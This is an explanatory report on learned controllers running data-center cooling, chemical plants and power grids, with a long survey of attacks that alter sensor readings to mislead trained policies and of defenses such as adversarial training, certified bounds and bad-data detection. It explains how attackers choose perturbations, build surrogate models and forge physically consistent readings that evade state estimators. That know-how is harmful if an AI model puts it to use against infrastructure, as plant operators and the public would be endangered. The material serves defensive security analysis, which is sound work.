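# Learned controllers in infrastructure operation: how they can be driven to unsafe states, and how their safety and security are assured

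## How learned controllers run plants, buildings and grids

A controller reads measurements from equipment and sends back commands that keep it in the condition its operators want. Most industrial controllers follow rules that engineers wrote. A learned controller learns some or all of its behavior from data, which can come from operating logs, trial and error in a simulator, or experience on the plant itself. Google gave one direct control of data-center cooling in 2018, and a chemical plant in Japan has used one to run part of a distillation process since 2022. Others have since run in commercial buildings and a gas plant, but grid operators have adopted them more slowly.

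Learned controllers send commands to pumps, valves and compressors, so an error or manipulation can overheat servers or spoil a product. In a chemical plant or on a grid, it can do much more harm. The severity depends largely on what the controller can command, how often it issues commands, and what equipment stands between those commands and the machine.

### The control loop in a chilled-water plant

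Many large buildings use chilled water for cooling. A large refrigeration machine called a chiller cools the water, and pumps push it through coils around the building. Fans blow warm room air across the coils, and the water returns to the chiller warmer. A second water loop carries the chiller's waste heat to an outdoor cooling tower, where evaporation removes it.

If the operators of this plant want the water leaving the chiller to be at 7 °C, that target is the setpoint. A sensor in the pipe measures the actual temperature, a controller compares it with the setpoint and computes a correction, and an actuator carries the correction out. Here the actuator is the drive that sets the compressor's speed; elsewhere it may be a valve motor or a fan. The water temperature changes, the sensor takes another reading, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call the loop closed because each command changes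 the measurement on which the next command depends. If the sensor reads two degrees too warm, the loop will hold the water two degrees too cold, and nothing inside the loop will show the error.

The usual controller for this job is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which adds up three corrections proportional to the present error, the accumulated error, and how fast the error is changing. In many plants it runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer next to the equipment that repeats the same fixed logic, often many times a second. Chemical plants tend to use a distributed control system (DCS), which connects many such controllers to a central control room.

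In most chiller plants, a hand-written rule set called the sequence of operations determines which machines run and at what setpoints, as Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) explain in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. Good rules are hard to write because the machines affect one another. For example, running the cooling-tower fans harder uses more electricity, but it gives the chillers colder water to reject heat into, so they use less. The best balance depends on the weather, the number of people in the building and how dirty the heat exchangers are. Most learned controllers in buildings and data centers do the job of these rules, one level above the PID loops.

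### Setpoints or actuators, advice or control

A controller that writes setpoints leaves the conventional loops in place. It can set a chiller's target temperature to 8 °C, for example, and the chiller's own controller then works to reach that target within its own limits. A controller that moves actuators directly sets the valve opening or fan speed itself, so no conventional temperature loop can compensate for a bad output. Alarms, interlocks (fixed logic that blocks dangerous combinations of commands) and shutdown systems normally stay in service.

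Learned controllers also differ in whether a person decides to apply their output. An advisory system shows a recommendation, which an operator enters or ignores. In closed-loop control, the command goes straight to the control system. Both kinds of output can occur in both modes, and company announcements about "AI control" often leave it unclear which combination is in use.

### Reinforcement learning and predictive control

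In reinforcement learning (RL), the controller receives a state $s_t$ at each time step $t$, which is a list of measurements, and issues an action $a_t$. A reward $r_t$, a single number, then scores the result. The policy $\pi$ is the function from states to actions, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]$$

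Here $T$ is the number of steps counted, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less a later reward is worth than an immediate one. In the chiller plants of Luo and colleagues, the state holds 50 measurements, the action holds 12 setpoints and on/off commands, and the reward is minus the energy the plant used in the last five minutes. The formula doesn't include safety, so designers have to add it, either as separate constraints on actions and measurements or as a penalty inside the reward. The deployments below differ in how they do this.

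Model-predictive control (MPC) starts from a model $f$ that gives the plant's next state from its present state and the command. At every step a solver looks $N$ steps ahead, a distance known as the horizon, and finds the cheapest sequence of commands:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\;\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\;\;x_k\in\mathcal{X},\;\;u_k\in\mathcal{U}$$

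The $x_k$ are predicted states, the $u_k$ are commands, $\ell$ is the cost of each step, and $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{U}$ are the sets of states and commands that the constraints allow. The controller applies only the first command, then measures the plant and solves the problem again.

In classical MPC, which is not learned, engineers write $f$ from physics, perhaps fitting a few parameters, and can read every line of it. *Nonlinearity handling in MPC for Power Congestion management in sub-transmission areas* is a typical case. It describes a zone of the grid and its storage device with linear equations and logical variables, which a standard integer-programming solver can handle. MPC is learned when $f$ comes from data, for instance when a neural network trained on operating logs replaces the equations. Google developed a data-driven MPC method for data-center cooling in 2018. Data-driven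 predictive control computes its predictions directly from recorded inputs and outputs, without an explicit model.

RL and learned MPC can be very similar. At each step, the RL controller of Luo and colleagues generates about 100,000 candidate actions, uses neural networks to predict the energy use and constrained measurements that would follow from each, and searches for the best. It has no policy network. Like learned MPC, it combines a learned model with an objective, constraints and a horizon, although its networks predict totals and extremes over the horizon instead of simulating it step by step. When assessing what could go wrong, it is more useful to know which parts of a controller were learned from data than whether its designers call it RL or MPC.

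### Cooling in data centers and buildings

From 2016, Google's data-center staff carried out cooling actions recommended by a system that Google developed with DeepMind, its AI laboratory. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that the staff learned some new practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the cooling load across more machines. But they found that following the system's advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the savings without the manual work. By August 2018 the system ran in closed loop in several data centers.

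One learned controller for data center cooling takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors every five minutes and sends it to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different combinations of actions would change future energy use. The software estimates its confidence in each candidate action and discards those with low confidence. It then checks the best remaining action against a list of safety constraints written by the data center's operators. The local control system checks the instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. This second check does not depend on the cloud software, so a wrong instruction arriving over the network still has to pass it. Operators can switch from AI control to the site's conventional rules at any time.

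Google reported that its data centers used 12 percent less energy per unit of cooling when the system launched, and around 30 percent less nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the increase in savings to the growing amount of training data. The figures are Google's own, and they compare the system with the same data centers' past performance, so changes in weather, load or equipment may account for some of the gain.

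Google and DeepMind later ran a more careful comparison with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. Luo and colleagues tested their controller at a university's chiller plant and at a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rules ran on alternate days. The researchers excluded the two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperature and building load. The learned controller used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other. These are also the companies' own figures, but the experimental design is much stronger. The project had also tuned Trane's rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat. However, the tests ran between the warm and cool seasons, and the controller saved most in cooler weather and at light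 loads, so the savings might well have been smaller in a hot summer.

In these trials, the controller had to meet 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later measurements. It could guarantee the action constraints because it considered only actions that met them. It relied on prediction for the measurement constraints, rejecting an action if the predicted measurement, plus a margin for disagreement among its networks, crossed the limit. This check could be wrong if the networks' predictions were wrong. The controller stayed within the measurement limits most of the time, about as often as Trane's rules did, and some of the limits were too tight for either. The building management system also ran its own safety checks and could alter a command before it reached the equipment.

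The data caused as much trouble as the constraints. Trane's rules had nearly always issued the same commands in the same conditions, so networks trained on logs of their operation often made predictions that hardly depended on the commands. These networks scored well on the historical data but were useless for choosing an action. The team wrote tests for this fault and came to prefer data that the learned controller had generated itself, including data from deliberate experiments on the live plant. The networks were retrained every day. Temperature readings also drifted, then jumped whenever a technician recalibrated the sensors.

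Meta's data centers cool servers with outside air. Since 2021, an RL policy at one pilot region has directly set the supply-airflow setpoint, which determines how fast the fans run. Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator of the building, starting from real historical conditions, because it judged that learning on live servers could breach service requirements or overheat equipment. The simulator can also produce weather and loads that the logs do not contain. Over the first couple of years, the region's supply fans used 20 percent less energy on average, and the site used 4 percent less water. Meta is the only source for these figures. It does not say how often the policy updates the setpoint.

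All three of these controllers work through conventional automation. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy that instead sends fan speeds and valve openings directly to the air-cooling units in a commercial data center in China. It sets them every five minutes, which takes 22 numbers for a room with 11 units. "Offline" means that the policy is trained only on a fixed set of logs, here 15 to 20 months from each of two server rooms, without a simulator or experiments on the plant. Such logs cover few unusual situations, and a policy can rate an untried action far too highly. To limit this, the researchers penalized actions far from the recorded ones and built some physics into the model. A graph network encodes which cooling units are near which sensors, and an added training term rewards agreement between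 the model's predictions forward and backward in time, because the underlying physical laws work in both directions.

The data center's operator let the researchers control four cooling units at first, then six, then all of them. Across more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the ratio of cooling energy to server energy was 14 to 21 percent lower than under PID control, and the researchers observed no breach of the temperature limit. Global Data Solutions, a company with four co-authors on the paper, paid for part of the work. Unlike Luo and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues put temperature into the reward, as a penalty that grows as the air in front of the servers nears the limit and passes it. The penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out. On a small test rig with 22 servers, two competing RL methods cut energy use but did poorly at keeping the temperature within bounds, so the data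 center result is little evidence that RL controllers in general stay within limits.

The percentages in these accounts measure different things. Google's figure is for the energy needed per unit of cooling, while Luo and colleagues' figure covers a whole chiller plant. Meta's 20 percent applies only to supply fans, and because a fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed, running it 7 percent slower saves about that much. In the first of the two Chinese server rooms, the cooling units' power draw fell from about 24 kilowatts to about 20, while the servers drew around 550.

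### Chemical and gas plants

The longest-running industrial case that its operator has described publicly is in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Neither PID nor advanced process control, a family of methods that includes MPC, could manage one distillation column there. Operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. An RL controller from the automation company Yokogawa now moves those valves directly. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff recall that operators were uneasy at first, and that several telephoned to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had never thought of.

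Yokogawa first trained the controller on a simulator it had built from plant data, and engineers reviewed the result. For six months the controller only recommended settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. It then ran in closed loop for 35 days, from January 17 to February 21, 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. ENEOS Materials formally adopted it in March 2023, after about a year of further testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller cut steam use by 40 percent compared with manual control. Under manual control, a person made adjustments four times an hour, so the figure is not a comparison with a well-tuned automatic controller.

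The controller was still in routine use in 2026. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's user conference that it had run for more than four years, through regular maintenance shutdowns, without problems in the model. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports his account in coverage that Yokogawa sponsored, so every figure on this plant comes from the vendor or its customer. The account is more persuasive about the safeguards ENEOS kept. Sakura said the model "was never the only safety barrier." Rule-based limits confine the controller's commands, the DCS alarms and interlocks remain active, and operators can switch back to ordinary DCS operation.

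Yokogawa has since moved to a harder setting, the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) describes several coordinated RL controllers there that directly control acid gas removal, the step that uses amine, a chemical solvent, to strip carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulfide out of natural gas. After training and evaluating the controllers on a simulator, the companies introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to use its safety functions. Amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 percent and electricity use by about 5 percent. These are early vendor figures, released in October 2025 while a detailed evaluation was still under way.

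### Power grids

Grid operators have published accounts of closed-loop controllers that are not learned, and of learned systems that give advice or run in simulation. None of the accounts discussed here clearly describes a learned controller sending commands to a live grid with no person in between. Utilities do not publish everything they run, so one may exist.

The clearest closed-loop case is a model predictive controller that RTE, the French transmission operator, designed for small zones of its network where wind and solar output can overload the lines. *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries* describes a plan in which a local controller sends orders to a battery and to power plants every five seconds, while a scheduler above it handles forecasts and preventive action. Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, presents the resulting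 system as a layer covering about ten substations. It follows setpoints from a central layer, and conventional protection beneath it reacts within milliseconds. The system controls real equipment automatically, but nothing in the published descriptions suggests that any part of it is learned.

*Autonomous Voltage Control for Grid Operation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Grid Mind, an RL framework for keeping grid voltages in range, with ideas from staff at the provincial utility in Jiangsu, China. A later paper, *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, reports a software prototype in the utility's control center that exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes and computed an action in under 20 milliseconds. The evidence that it worked comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid,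 and the paper's summary does not claim that the grid carried out the commands.

Most research since then has been done in simulators. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) attributes the limited real-world use of RL to strict safety requirements, brittle behavior in rare disturbances and poor performance on unfamiliar network layouts. In its simulated tests, plain RL policies performed badly when lines failed.

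The "AI dispatchers" that Chinese utilities introduced in 2026 are mostly large models that analyze data and draft plans. At the Yalong River hydro, wind and solar base, the model can produce several dispatch plans within minutes, and staff make the final decision, according to 新华社's *给千万千瓦级清洁能源基地配上AI“指挥官”* (2026). In Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing, a dispatch system on trial since February requires a rule check and a person's confirmation for every instruction, 李 (2026) reports in *雄安有个“电力智能管家”*. People in the industry expect this division of labor to last for quite some time, according to 经济参考报's *迎峰度夏迎来“AI调度员” “AI+能源”加速落地应用* (2026). The tools the US Energy Department is funding under its Genesis Mission likewise support operators, Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*.

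Two Chinese systems are closer to the boundary between advising operators and controlling equipment. In Shenzhen, a dispatch model that filters alarms became part of the grid's self-healing process in 2026, and that process now restores 10-kilovolt equipment in an average of 1.5 minutes. 科技日报's *国内首个超大城市电网调度大模型“天璇-灵曦”在深圳运行满周年* (2026) does not make clear whether the model operates switches or only contributes to the strategy that conventional automation executes. The other system is used in virtual power plants, which coordinate many small loads and batteries at the edge of the grid as if they were one power station. In Xinhua's *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation* (2026), a State Grid supervisor in Sichuan described AI scheduling the charging and discharging of electric cars that join such a plant, within the range and battery limits their owners set.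 By the end of June 2026, China's virtual power plants could together adjust about 20 gigawatts.

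## Altered sensor readings that mislead a trained policy

A false reading misleads any controller, whether it is a PID loop or a neural network. But a PID loop depends on one reading, and engineers can work out beforehand how it will respond to an error. A learned policy that takes in dozens of readings may respond strongly to a particular combination of small errors, which ordinary testing is unlikely to include. An observation perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the readings, chosen to produce such a response.

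### The attack as an optimization problem

Let $s_t$ be the true state of the plant at step $t$, which honest sensors would report. The attacker adds a change $\delta_t$, and the policy acts on the sum:

$$a_t=\pi(s_t+\delta_t),\qquad s_{t+1}=f(s_t,a_t),\qquad \|\delta_t\|_p\le\epsilon$$

Here $f$ stands for the plant's physics. The altered reading appears only in the first equation because the plant evolves from its true state, so a false reading does no harm until the policy acts on it. The last condition limits the size of the change. With $p=\infty$, no reading may change by more than $\epsilon$, and with $p=0$, at most $\epsilon$ readings may change. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) credits Zhang and colleagues with first defining this problem, in 2020.

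Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, wrote down two goals an attacker might have. One is to move the action as far as possible from what the policy would otherwise have chosen, and the other is to steer the plant toward a chosen series of states, such as an overloaded line:

$$\max_{\delta_t}\; d\big(\pi(s_t+\delta_t),\,\pi(s_t)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad \min_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} d\big(s_t,\,s_t^{\text{target}}\big)$$

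The function $d$ measures distance. Steering the plant over many steps is harder than distorting the action because the attacker has to predict how the plant will respond. Distorting the action requires no model of the plant, but the distorted action can be far from the intended one and still be harmless.

The more readings a policy takes, the further chosen errors can shift its action compared with random errors of the same size. Suppose a policy takes 100 readings, and a 1 percent error in any one of them shifts its action by 0.1 unit. If an attacker picks the sign of each error so that all the shifts add up, the action moves by 100 × 0.1 = 10 units. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical shift is √100 × 0.1 = 1 unit. The ratio of the two shifts is the square root of the number of readings, so it would be about seven for the 50 measurements in the chiller-plant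 controller of Luo and colleagues, if they all carried similar weight. Real policies aren't this linear, and actuators have limits, but the arithmetic explains why a controller can pass a test with random sensor noise and fail with chosen errors of the same size.

The same arithmetic applies to any controller with many inputs, including MPC. A neural network can also have a steep response to its inputs that nobody designed, because ordinary training rewards good actions in the states that come up during training but doesn't limit how sharply the action changes between those states.

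### What the attacker has to know

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can observe the readings and change them before they reach the policy. They differ in what the attacker knows about the policy. A white-box attacker has the network's parameters and can directly compute which small change to the readings changes the policy's output most. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah, 2024) treats this case as an upper bound on the risk, and notes that someone could obtain the parameters without the access needed to take over the whole system.

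A query-only attacker lacks the parameters but can submit inputs and observe the resulting actions. The attacker can estimate the same direction by comparing the outputs for slightly higher and slightly lower values of each reading. Chen and colleagues used this method and call it realistic, but with 100 readings, each estimate takes 200 trial inputs, and a live controller that acts once every five minutes cannot process them in time. The attacker would need a copy of the controller, or an interface that returns actions without carrying them out.

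Other attacks need no queries. Broda-Milian and colleagues trained a stand-in network on a controller's past readings and actions, then used it to design the altered readings. The attack worked but required larger distortions for a similar effect. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses 20 recorded episodes of safe operation per controller and a simulator of the same task. In tests on five simulated robot and driving tasks, each at three distortion sizes, it did more damage than every other method with the same access in 12 of the 15 combinations. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the controller's internal estimates of reward and safety cost.

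Those controllers ran robots, and an attacker may find it much harder to build a faithful simulator of a refinery. But plants routinely archive years of readings and commands, and share them with vendors, so keeping the policy secret is weak protection. Protecting the path from sensor to policy matters more, because every one of these attacks depends on it. (A trigger planted during training works differently, as does a forged forecast given to a predictive controller.)

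### Experiments on simulated grids

Chen and colleagues tested a voltage-control task on a simulated grid with 39 buses, the points where lines, generators or loads connect. The controller sets the output of generators and storage, and loses reward for wasted energy, overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. They trained two RL agents, one with PPO and one with A2C, both standard algorithms, and compared them with an MPC that had a simplified model of the grid. They altered the sensor readings by at most 5 percent, measured on normalized values. The table gives average reward over 200 test samples, where values closer to zero are better.

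| Controller | No attack | Random changes | Chosen changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| RL agent (PPO) | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| RL agent (A2C) | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

Deliberately chosen changes to the readings did far more damage than random ones, consistent with the arithmetic above, and they hurt the RL agents much more than the MPC. The scores were noisy, so a difference of about a point means little. The standard deviations under attack were 12.5 for PPO and 6.1 for A2C, and PPO scored better with random noise than with clean readings. The MPC also had knowledge of the grid that the RL agents lacked. The experiment is good evidence that these two agents were fragile, but weaker evidence that RL is more fragile than MPC in general.

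In another test, on a smaller 6-bus grid, altered readings meant to steer the physical system led the PPO agent to charge a battery during peak load, and one line was overloaded for more than 8 of the 24 hours tested.

In *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) studied an agent that recommends ways to reroute power when lines become congested. They used a simulated 14-bus grid and averaged the results over 35 runs, each lasting up to four weeks of simulated time. One set of tests imitated ordinary faults, with missing or wrong values that lasted half an hour on average. In another, a gradient-based attacker altered readings at every step, by at most 10 percent, to make the agent's preferred action look worse. In a third, the attacker was an RL policy trained to reduce the agent's long-run reward, and it chose when and how to intervene.

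Under the gradient-based attacker, total reward and time until grid failure stayed above 90 percent of their values in the undisturbed case, and reward per action rose above 120 percent. Under the RL-trained attacker, all three measures fell below 30 percent.

Timing is probably a large part of the explanation. For much of the day a grid has spare capacity, so a poor switching decision does little harm and the agent can reverse it later. When lines are close to their limits, the same decision can overload one, which then disconnects and shifts its power onto neighboring lines. The gradient-based attacker accounted for only the current action and treated every step alike. It changed fewer than 2 actions per 1,000 steps, and the replacements often resembled the originals. The RL-trained attacker changed about 53 per 1,000, and because it had learned from whole episodes, it could concentrate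 on moments when a mistake would lead to failure. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) gives a simple example of the same effect, in which a robot that is about to fall is more sensitive to a false reading than one standing firmly.

However, the two attackers differed in more than timing. The RL-trained one could also replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number, so not all its changes stayed within 10 percent. A line flow that suddenly reads zero is much easier to notice. The ordinary faults also included zeros and did far less damage, which suggests that the choice of moment and target mattered more than the extreme values, but the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

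Broda-Milian and colleagues similarly found that an attack can change many actions without doing much harm. Their controller charged and discharged a simulated building's battery, using real data on household energy use. An attack that tried to cause any wrong action succeeded at almost every step but had a relatively small effect on power consumption. An attack that tried to cause the worst action at each step more than tripled consumption but obviously distorted the readings. Their method, which pushed the controller from charging toward discharging or the reverse, more than doubled the effect of the first attack with similar distortions. Counting changed actions can therefore greatly overstate or understate the harm an attack does.

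### Training on false readings

The most common defense is adversarial training, which includes altered readings in the training data so that the policy learns actions that work despite them. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) applied it to a simulated 123-bus distribution network. Every hour, the policy set solar inverters, capacitor banks, transformer taps and batteries. Over 50 simulated days, an ordinary policy had 650 voltage violations without an attack and 5,437 under a white-box attack that refined its changes to the readings over many small steps. A policy trained against that attack had none. It also earned slightly more reward than the ordinary policy without an attack.

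That is an impressive result, but the test was fairly easy for the defense. The attack was no larger than the one used in training, and the test didn't include an attacker that learned when to strike, the kind that caused the damage in the experiment of Tjhay and colleagues. Changes to the voltage readings were limited to 0.1. If that is a fraction of nominal voltage, as the set-up suggests, it equals the full width of the permitted band, and a crude range check would have flagged many of the altered values.

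The attack used in training also mattered. A policy trained against a simpler, one-step attack still had 257 violations under the stronger attack. The policy trained on the stronger attack had no violations under either, but it switched equipment about 40 percent more often under the one-step attack than under the one it had trained on. Frequent switching wears out tap changers and capacitor switches.

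In an acceptance test, reward is a poor substitute for counting how often the plant leaves its limits. Against the ordinary policy, the one-step attack reduced the reward more than the stronger attack did, yet caused only 3,000 violations.

Adversarial training can give narrow protection. In *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021) attacked prize-winning grid agents by disconnecting lines, which changes the grid itself but leaves the sensor readings accurate. One winning agent survived an average of 46 steps out of 864 against a learned attacker, but 333 after training against such an attacker. Training on random line failures didn't help against the learned attacker, and the agent lasted only 24 steps. Fan and colleagues likewise found that the adversarial training they tested gave robots inconsistent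 protection.

Adversarial training assumes that the designer can anticipate the attacker, and it mostly protects against the attacks used in training. Choosing the strength of those attacks is also hard. Attacks that are too strong can make the task unsolvable, so that the policy learns nothing, while weak ones give little robustness, according to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, that the method also takes a lot of computing. A controller that retrains every day, like the one Luo and colleagues tested, would have to repeat that computation each time.

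### Smoother policies and certified bounds

Another approach is to penalize the policy during training whenever a small change in its input causes a large change in its action. This has a theoretical basis. Zhang and colleagues proved that the performance lost to an attacker is bounded by how much the policy varies between neighboring readings. In outline:

$$\max_s\big[V(s)-\tilde V(s)\big]\;\le\; C\,\max_{s}\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat s)\big)$$

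$V$ is the expected total reward with unaltered readings, and $\tilde V$ is the expected total reward under the worst possible alteration. $B(s)$ is the set of readings the attacker can substitute for $s$, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant $C$ depends on the size of the rewards and grows quickly as the discount factor $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the bound can be too loose to rule anything out for a controller with a long horizon.

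In tests by Fan and colleagues, this kind of smoothing reduced the harm from attacks. But it also makes the policy respond less to real temperature rises, because a real rise and a forged one of the same size produce the same reading.

Restricting the controller to a few distinct actions can have a similar effect. When Broda-Milian and colleagues gave the same algorithm a fixed set of charging levels instead of a continuous range, the damage fell by about three quarters. But this helps only if one action is clearly better than the rest. Chen and colleagues tested an agent that reconfigures a grid, and its top few actions had nearly equal scores. Small changes to the readings changed their order, and the average reward fell from 202 to 42.

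Certified methods go further and guarantee a minimum level of performance for every alteration within a stated bound, including untested ones. One common technique adds random noise to the readings before the policy acts. The expected result is then an average over many neighboring readings, which a bounded alteration can shift only by a limited amount. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends such guarantees to controllers trained both to score well on average and to avoid bad outcomes. More caution in training raised the guaranteed performance at first, then lowered it as the policies became too conservative.

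*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) starts from the loss of performance an operator would accept and computes how far the sensors' behavior can depart from the model before the loss exceeds that limit. This calculation may be more useful to plant engineers, who could compare the margin with calibration records. The main version of the problem assumes the same departure in every state, so it fits a drifting sensor better than an attacker who chooses when to alter the readings.

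All of these guarantees depend on choosing a suitable bound for the perturbation. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* points out that a perturbation size that suits one system or training method can be unsuitable for another. A change of 0.05 on a normalized scale may be within one sensor's noise but physically unrealistic for another. A guarantee about total reward also doesn't ensure that a temperature stays below its limit. When training uses certified bounds to make successful attacks less likely, the attacks that do succeed are just as damaging as before, according to *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024).

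Designers can also filter a policy's inputs without changing the policy itself. *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) tests three filters on a simulated highway-driving policy. Under attack, the policy's average reward fell from 30.6 to 5.9. Each filter alone raised it to only about 7, while averaging the three filters' outputs raised it to 18.4. The attack did not account for the filters, so these results probably overstate how well the defense works.

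### Would bad-data detection catch it?

Grid control centers already check their readings against physics. They collect more measurements than they strictly need, find the grid state $\hat x$ that fits them best, and compare each measurement $z_i$ with the value $h_i(\hat x)$ which that state implies:

$$J=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(\frac{z_i-h_i(\hat x)}{\sigma_i}\right)^{2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the normal noise of meter $i$, and a value of $J$ above a threshold raises an alarm. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026) simulates a 14-bus system with 68 measurements and 27 unknowns. In this simulation, $J$ is normally about 40, and the alarm threshold is about 57.

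Neither Chen and colleagues nor Tjhay and colleagues report running their altered readings through such a test. Chen and colleagues assume that small changes would pass, and Tjhay and colleagues cite an earlier paper for the claim that state estimation cannot detect changes of up to 10 percent. I doubt that changes chosen only to move a policy's action would pass. The meters in the simulation of Liu and colleagues have noise of 1 percent, so a 5 percent change to every reading moves each one by five standard deviations. If the pattern of changes is unrelated to the power-flow equations, about 41/68 of its squared size should remain in the mismatch, and $J$ would rise to roughly 1,000. Real meters are noisier and real grid models contain errors, so operators may need a looser threshold, but even a much looser one would flag a $J$ that high.

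The check works only if it covers the numbers the policy receives. In the experiment by Tjhay and colleagues, the attacker intercepts the agent's input, which may happen after state estimation. In that case the detector would examine unaltered readings while the policy acted on altered ones. Comparing the detector's data with the policy's input would be an easy precaution.

A more capable attacker can choose a false grid state and forge the readings that physics implies for it. Because these readings are consistent with one another, $J$ barely changes. This once required a detailed model of the grid, but neural networks can now learn the pattern from past measurements. Liu and colleagues tested three such methods, and conventional detection caught at most 5 percent of the forgeries, about the rate at which it flags genuine readings. However, the networks had learned the regular part of the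 data and left out much of the random meter noise, so $J$ was typically 4 to 44 times lower than normal. Adding an alarm for unusually low values caught 89 to 99 percent of the forgeries. That fell to 70 percent in a test with correlated meter noise, and the researchers did not consider attackers who adapt to the new alarm.

*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who had no grid model and, in most tests, controlled only some of the sensors. On a simulated 300-bus grid, the forged readings passed one standard bad-data test 83 percent of the time and another 86 percent of the time. Readings outside the attacker's control can still expose an inconsistency, so protecting some sensors is worthwhile even if an operator can't protect them all.

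These forgeries were meant to mislead the state estimator, and steering a learned policy at the same time is harder. In the 14-bus example, an attacker who must keep the readings physically consistent can change them in roughly 27 independent directions instead of 68. That may still be enough to steer the policy. *ConAML* (2020) found that physically constrained changes could still greatly reduce the accuracy of learned attack detectors for power grids and water treatment. The figure an operator would most want is how much damage an attacker can do to a learned controller while also passing a physics check, and none of the experiments above measures it.

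Buildings and data centers rarely have anything like a grid's state estimator, but simpler checks are available. The heat that chilled water picks up, calculated from its flow and temperature rise, should roughly match the load the chiller reports. Comparing successive readings also helps. Broda-Milian and colleagues could make altered readings statistically indistinguishable from unaltered ones when the readings were pooled, but the jumps from one step to the next revealed the alterations.

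Cross-checks need redundant sensors and a regularly updated model. They also raise false alarms. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, a check every five minutes would produce about 14 a day. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) describes discarding suspect observations after an alarm, which works only where the system can tolerate a skipped action. A chilled-water plant can usually hold its setpoints for another five minutes, but a fast voltage controller may be unable to wait. A safety monitor that relies on the same falsified sensors needs these checks as much as the policy does.

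### From simulated grids to real ones

All the grid results above come from simulations, mostly of small networks. A larger grid has more readings for an attacker to align, which in principle makes the attack stronger. But the attacker also needs access to more of them, and the operator has more redundant measurements to check them against. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

The simulations also leave out most of what surrounds a real controller. In the use case that Tjhay and colleagues describe, a human dispatcher decides whether to accept each recommendation, but in their tests the simulator carried out the agent's choices directly. There is also no clear public case of a learned controller running a live grid on its own, so there is no operating record to compare with the simulated failures.

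*Learning-Enabled Adaptive Voltage Protection Against Load Alteration Attacks On Smart Grids* (2024) is somewhat closer to practice. The attacker falsifies temperature readings from internet-connected heating and cooling equipment to disturb the grid's load, and a learned layer responds by adjusting the thresholds of the existing voltage protection. The researchers tested this defense with hardware in the loop, meaning that physical equipment ran against a simulated system. The test is evidence that the defense can run in real time, but it doesn't show how often a real attack would succeed.

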